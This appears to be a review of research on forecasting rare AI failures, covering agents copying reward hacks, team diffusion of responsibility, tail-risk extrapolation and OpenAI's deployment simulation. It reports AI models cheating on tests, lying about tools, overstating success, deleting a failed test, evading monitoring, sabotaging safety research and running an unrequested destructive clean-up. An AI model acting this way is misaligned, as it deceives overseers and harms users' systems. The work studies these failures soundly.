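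Researchers also have trouble measuring what they want to predict. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. When the data concerned unpopular aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% that other researchers had found after training on malicious code. Training data may not need to be malicious to cause misalignment, or such low rates may depend heavily on the grader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual single rate varies with the AI judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. A low overall rate can also hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

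Reversing misalignment may also be less predictable than it seemed. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A few good examples also seemed to be enough in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), until the researchers noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. Once they removed this difference, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

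It is still unclear how often ordinary commercial training has such effects. Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Evans describes a later experiment in which Anthropic researchers kept close to the company's normal training and let a model learn to cheat on some coding tasks. That model became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. He also says that Anthropic found some misalignment in models it had trained, for internal safety tests, to answer every request. Nobody had intended this, and the models' users had not known about it.

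### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A developer can also change a system without retraining, by having several copies of a model work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn reward hacking from their teammates. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

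Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The agent was not allowed to write code for particular test cases, and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. It could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic label showed whether the system had accepted each piece.

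These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, with a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
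| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between 4% and 94% is very large. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who had tested only single agents would have measured the 7% accurately but been wrong about the team, because her tests lacked the input that changed the agents' behaviour. This is a distribution shift, and more tests of single agents would not have corrected the error.

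Cheating could also spread from a single agent. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

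However, the habit did not always last. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so the influence seems to have come mostly from what was still in the conversation.

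Warnings from honest teammates worked best if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends checking code against hidden tests before labelling it as accepted, which would remove the false approval rather than rely on warnings to counter it.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. However, Vaid mentions another 2026 study with a different ranking of models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The studies tested different versions in different set-ups, so their results do not contradict each other, but a developer should not assume that one company's models will always avoid copying cheats.

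The experiments cannot be used to estimate how often real teams would cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Real tests also contain faults, but nobody has measured how often agents at work encounter a test that they can pass only by cheating.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

Agents can also do worse in a team without copying anything bad. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

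One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case meant a death. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

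Teams gave up more safety than single agents did, as measured by the share of sepsis cases their programs caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second job, the agents had to write a program that recommends popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. This contradicts the prediction one might make from the first job's figures, that more capable models make less safe teams. Testing a single agent would not have predicted either result, and testing the team on one job would have poorly predicted its result on the other.

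Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. They were also less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed, often because the fault lay outside their own part. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair, the difference between single agents and teams shrank by 84%.

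That figure should be treated with some caution because another AI model identified these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. This could have biased its findings, even though it had to support each one with a quotation. For the news program, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

This surprise came from complexity, not ignorance. Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders since the 1960s, so a developer could easily have put it on her list. But even if she knew every agent's weights and instructions, she would find it hard to calculate how strongly the effect would influence nine interacting agents. In this case, she can run the team and see. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times, which was enough to reveal the large gaps but would be far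 too few to find a rare disaster.

Running the team also made it possible to compare remedies. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis job but were unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work was no more reliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis job. On the news job, it worked for four of the five models but left teams of Opus 4.6 eight points short.

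All five models came from one company, and the researchers designed the two jobs so that the goals conflicted. A real hospital might be able to pay for more treatment, or a doctor might notice that the program was sending sick patients home. A developer who adopts the remedy would still have to test it on her own team and task.

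## Experiments on forecasting rare failures

A developer may be able to forecast failures that never appear in her tests, because some tests come closer to failure than others. Flood engineers similarly use fifty years of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in five hundred years. The zero-failure bound does not take near misses into account, so it is the same for a thousand harmless answers however close they came to being harmful.

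### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues give each input a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the system came to failing on it. For a language model, they start from the probability p that a query leads to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the developer can calculate p from the model's word probabilities without seeing the model write it.

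The method has five steps:

1. Measure p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
2. Rank the scores. With 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction S of queries that reach them, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
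4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast for the riskiest one is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 queries passes through a score of −2 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. Then a is about −4.6 and b about −13.8, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score:

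| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

If the developer sent each of her 1,000 test queries once, she would have about a 97% chance of seeing no failure. But in a million queries, she should expect to find one that produces a failure more than a third of the time.

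The double logarithm ensures that the extended line can never give a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, provides a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. In one of them, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, the plot is nearly straight. The theory doesn't guarantee that a language model's scores will follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with a loose analogy to scaling laws, but rely mostly on experiments.

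### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. Using four models from Anthropic, the researchers based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), though the probabilities ranged very widely and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of more than 200. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

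Much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would exceed a given probability, single forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six. Averaging the forecasts from many different tests reduced the error to a factor of between two and three. A developer normally has only one test, but can make it larger.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence also misses cases where a model gives the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. However, this way of avoiding a large test itself required at least a million answers.

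The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of five percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad option more likely than not, the line's error was 14 points, only modestly lower than the bell curve's 18.

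None of these forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the test, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but have not tested it.

### Two assumptions

The forecast depends on the scores continuing along the same straight line beyond the test. The line will overshoot if the scores level off, perhaps because they approach a ceiling, and fall short if they climb faster. In either case, the ten highest scores in the test may appear to lie on a perfectly straight line.

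It also depends on the test containing the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the trick, but 100,000 queries in deployment will include it about ten times. If the test missed it, the forecast in the table for the riskiest query would be 19%, but the true figure would be at least 50%. The developer would have no warning, because the ordinary queries would produce the same line whether or not the trick existed.

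Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, turn these assumptions into a formula for the error. For large tests, and tails that are not too sharply curved, it is roughly

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from random sampling, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor. With ten scores, the line is too steep on average, which tends to push the forecast up. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. A different rule for assigning fractions to the ranked scores can remove the bias but not the scatter.

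The other two terms depend on the model. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, whereas a kind of input missing from the test can only make it too low. Distribution shift adds another error, which can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, even if the test and deployment distributions look almost identical.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on prompts from users' conversations with ChatGPT that had been marked as toxic. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For all eleven, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

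These figures make the method look worse than it would in careful use, because forty-four prompts is a tiny test and each factor comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst. On several other measures from the same collection of conversations, including answer length, the forecasts tended to be too high. But the noise normally pushes forecasts up, so underestimates this large suggest that the tails had the wrong shape or that the small tests lacked the worst kinds of prompt.

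### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small simulated test set and a large simulated deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

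In one setting, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was an attack that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than 2 afterwards. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

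The other setting was a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Rare layouts contained many traps. The risk score measured how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. The new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to play better cut it by a factor of 15. The new training did better only after the researchers fitted a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and the other to 26.

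### Safer, or only easier to forecast?

Better forecasts are not evidence of a safer model, since a model that leaked its password to everybody would be perfectly predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to prevent such solutions by blocking the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. When they left out this safeguard in an early version of the password game, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

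The safeguard and the main training recipe together lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. But ordinary safety training achieved about the same reduction, so the new method's advantage in this setting was its better forecast.

The risk score covered only the first word piece of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password a few words later. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 of them contained the password, and 170 of those leaks began after the first word piece. After training, none contained it. This is good evidence that the training had not merely moved the leaks to later in the reply, but the sample is too small to confirm a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude. By the zero-failure bound, the result is compatible with a leak in about one reply in 2,700.

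The first training runs on toxic prompts improved the forecasts and lowered the risk scores enormously, but the models could no longer answer ordinary questions, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been applied at the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as a success. They later used a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move. It cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of only about three, but the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

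For developers, the most important limitation is that the training pool included the rare attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models on new passwords and new layouts, but only with kinds of attack and trap that had appeared in training. In one experiment, the pretend tests contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployments contained the others. The training still worked, but it used samples from every family. Nothing in the method would make a model's behaviour match the forecast under an attack that nobody had collected.

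### Estimating the probability directly

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how often random inputs make a model produce one particular word piece, whereas Jones and colleagues ask how risky the riskiest input will be. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models about four billion times on each kind of input. This was feasible only because the models were very small, with one, two or four layers.

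Two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output beat plain random sampling. Importance sampling, which did best, used a computer search for inputs that produce the output. The other approach, which didn't need to find such an input, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the output.

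Wu and Hilton are even more interested in methods that do not need to find a failure, because finding one is sometimes impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if one treats the scrambling as random. Schwarzer and Niekum's reason to avoid searching for failures is that deliberately causing severe ones may be dangerous, even in a test.

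Later results on the same small models make importance sampling look less reliable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the searches often failed for the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Recombining records avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

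Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the path to a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next, the final event has a chance of one in a billion, but no single stage is hard to measure. The method's estimates were less biased than those from recombined records. However, recombination scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, so a developer looking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it.

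Other researchers have moved to larger models and whole answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. This estimates the probability of a harmful answer to one query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, which would reduce the computation needed for Jones and colleagues' forecasts and remove the need for a fixed sentence. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

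Angell and colleagues also show that one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will always refuse a harmful request. When they took the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, one model with eight billion parameters complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Small changes in wording could also greatly change the risk. One request for ways to spread xenophobia had about a one in eight million chance of getting a harmful answer, but a paraphrase with almost the same meaning had a 28% chance.

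They then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was less than three times as large as the test set, and the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have been in both. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

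### What no curve can reveal

Extrapolation deals with uncertainty. If deployment brings more inputs of the kinds in the test, the highest test scores help predict the worst score in deployment, and a larger test improves the forecast. The trick that one query in 10,000 uses is also a matter of uncertainty, as long as the developer can sample from real use. A test of 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including it. With a smaller test, she could use the missing mass to estimate how many deployment queries will be of kinds she has not seen, but not how dangerous they will be.

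*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test prompt comes from 2026, this model and a harmless one could have identical scores, and therefore the same line and forecast. Adding more prompts from 2026 would not separate them. If nobody has thought of a trigger like this, the limit is ignorance. Once somebody has, testing for it may be as easy as changing the date in the prompt.

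The behaviour has to be on a list as well, since a score for leaking passwords contains no information about other kinds of failure.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to rely less on a list of anticipated inputs. A developer could define a distribution that gives every possible prompt some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance that the model does something catastrophic. She would not have to think of testing prompts that mention the year 2032, because the distribution would already include them. She would still need a precise definition of "catastrophic" and a way to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

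This removes the need to know the trigger, but it requires a very hard calculation. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that do the calculation without running the model on particular inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a step towards this by tracking a statistical summary of all the inputs through a network, layer by layer. Its mathematical guarantee is for very wide, untrained networks with random weights.

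## Forecasts made before release compared with behaviour after it

In the experiments described so far, researchers compared their forecasts with results they had produced themselves. Real use is a harder test, because researchers don't choose what users type. The most detailed published comparison of this kind comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models in ChatGPT would misbehave, then counted how often they did. They call the method deployment simulation.

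### Replaying old conversations

The method uses people's conversations with the previous model to forecast how the next one will behave:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
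4. Have an AI grader count the answers that show each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast. Freeze them, along with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose somebody asked the old model for holiday ideas and then for the price of a train ticket. The simulation keeps both questions and the old model's first answer, and the new model answers the question about the ticket. If the new model falsely claims to have looked up the price, the grader records a lie about using tools. The user never sees this answer, so the simulation does not show how she would have replied. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

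Because the prompts are a random sample of ordinary use, the failure rate in the sample is a direct estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. The list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour included eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine that were mostly forms of misalignment, such as lying about tools. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

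The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the researchers could not have fitted these forecasts to the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

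### How accurate the forecasts were

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
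| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent. The third got the direction right but was too low, and the last three would have misled anyone who relied on them.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. OpenAI usually judges this by testing each model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues could compare this method with the simulation for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

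This comparison covers only 13 cases. The difficult prompts missed six of them, but three of those misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts and the test therefore could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. With the smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the difficult prompts 16.

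OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast does almost as well, at about 0.87. Some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in every model, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcomes.

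The formal test also did not support the team's main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would have been if the forecast were right. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average (p = 0.66). The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts.

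The simulation was closer than the old rates for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer can't use this to choose between the methods, since she doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. However, the old rates can never be used to predict a change. Lies about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. If two methods have the same average accuracy, one that sometimes predicts such changes can be much more useful.

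The comparison can also miss the grader's errors, because the forecast and the measured outcome both depend on the same grader. If it misses half of all lies about tools, it will miss about half in the simulation and half in real use, and the two rates will still agree. Agreement shows that the developer can predict the grader's verdicts, but people have to check separately whether those verdicts are right.

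### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. Each instance does little harm, but nobody had listed it as a possible behaviour before it appeared, which makes it a clear example of ignorance.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 writing new answers. An automated audit found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it before release. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour in its new answers, so the old conversations did not need to contain it. Tests written for known failures would probably have missed it. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

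An audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release found no new kind of misalignment. The calculation of what this rules out assumes that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption is generous, since an auditor could easily overlook ten odd answers among 700,000.

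Once calculator hacking was on the list, the problem was uncertainty rather than ignorance, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was still badly wrong. The actual rate was 21 times the simulated rate. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought calculator hacking had almost disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast like this can go wrong in two ways. The simulated setting may differ from the real product, for instance because a search tool responds differently. Williams and colleagues call this an environment error. People may also use the new model differently from the old one, which is a distribution shift.

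To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself. This replay has the right inputs, so any difference from the actual rate comes from the environment, apart from sampling noise. The total error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / replay on the new model's conversations) × (that replay / actual rate)

The ratio of the forecast to the replay rate measures the input shift, and the ratio of the replay rate to the actual rate measures the environment error. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay gives 20 and the actual rate is 40. Each ratio is then one half, and the forecast is four times too low. If the actual rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel, and the forecast would be right by luck.

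For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

Errors of this kind are somewhat encouraging, because engineers can work on their own simulator but cannot control what people will ask. A new forecast that came true would be more reassuring. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that it changed the simulator so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly check those forecasts. A replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations still had a median error of 1.5, so the simulator is still imperfect.

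OpenAI now compares simulations of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulations of GPT-5.5. It replayed the same kind of conversations with both models so that flaws in the simulator would affect both results and partly cancel out. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI tested several kinds of misbehaviour without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

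The small error from input shift may also not generalise, since people use each GPT-5 model much as they used the last. Even so, rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week, and for the typical kind they varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during the period, which may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which would help if the changes are gradual.

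### Simulating an agent's tools

An ordinary chat is fairly easy to replay because it is mostly text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because it may include hundreds of tool calls, each of which can depend on files that have since changed. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous because it might delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the computer would have replied. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the second model four kinds of help:

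- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and replies
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. When the simulator had no help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, while also strengthening the judge, and another judge might rely on different clues. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated session 42% of the time.

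Some evidence suggests that these simulations predict real behaviour. OpenAI forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, it saw increases similar in size to those it had forecast, though such actions remained rare. In one case, the agent could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

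Some of the replayed sessions came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's staff were already using, so the forecast was not based purely on the use of an old model. These sessions are a sensible source of data, but a developer has them only after letting some people use the model.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

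Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour in 63.9% of comparisons, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. In the test, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its real-world rate, even though the public conversations used for the test were two to three years old. An outside auditor with access to GPT-5.1 before release might also have found it.

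Forecasts from the public data had errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. This is to be expected, since about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a model had a doubt that it then hid.

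Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which don't share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset, and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ranking these models by how often their answers were flagged gave an almost identical order to ranking them by their Petri results (a rank correlation of 0.97).

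Everyday chats may reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake, or both methods may mainly measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits doubt. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which explanation is right. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

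Independent researchers can also measure misbehaviour after release. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce itself. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. These rates are not comparable with those of Williams and colleagues, because Zhang counted sessions and they counted single answers in ChatGPT.

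### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

All these forecasts assume that the model behaves in the simulation as it will in use. Evaluation awareness could make that assumption false, and by 2025 models were already good at telling tests from real use when asked. Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

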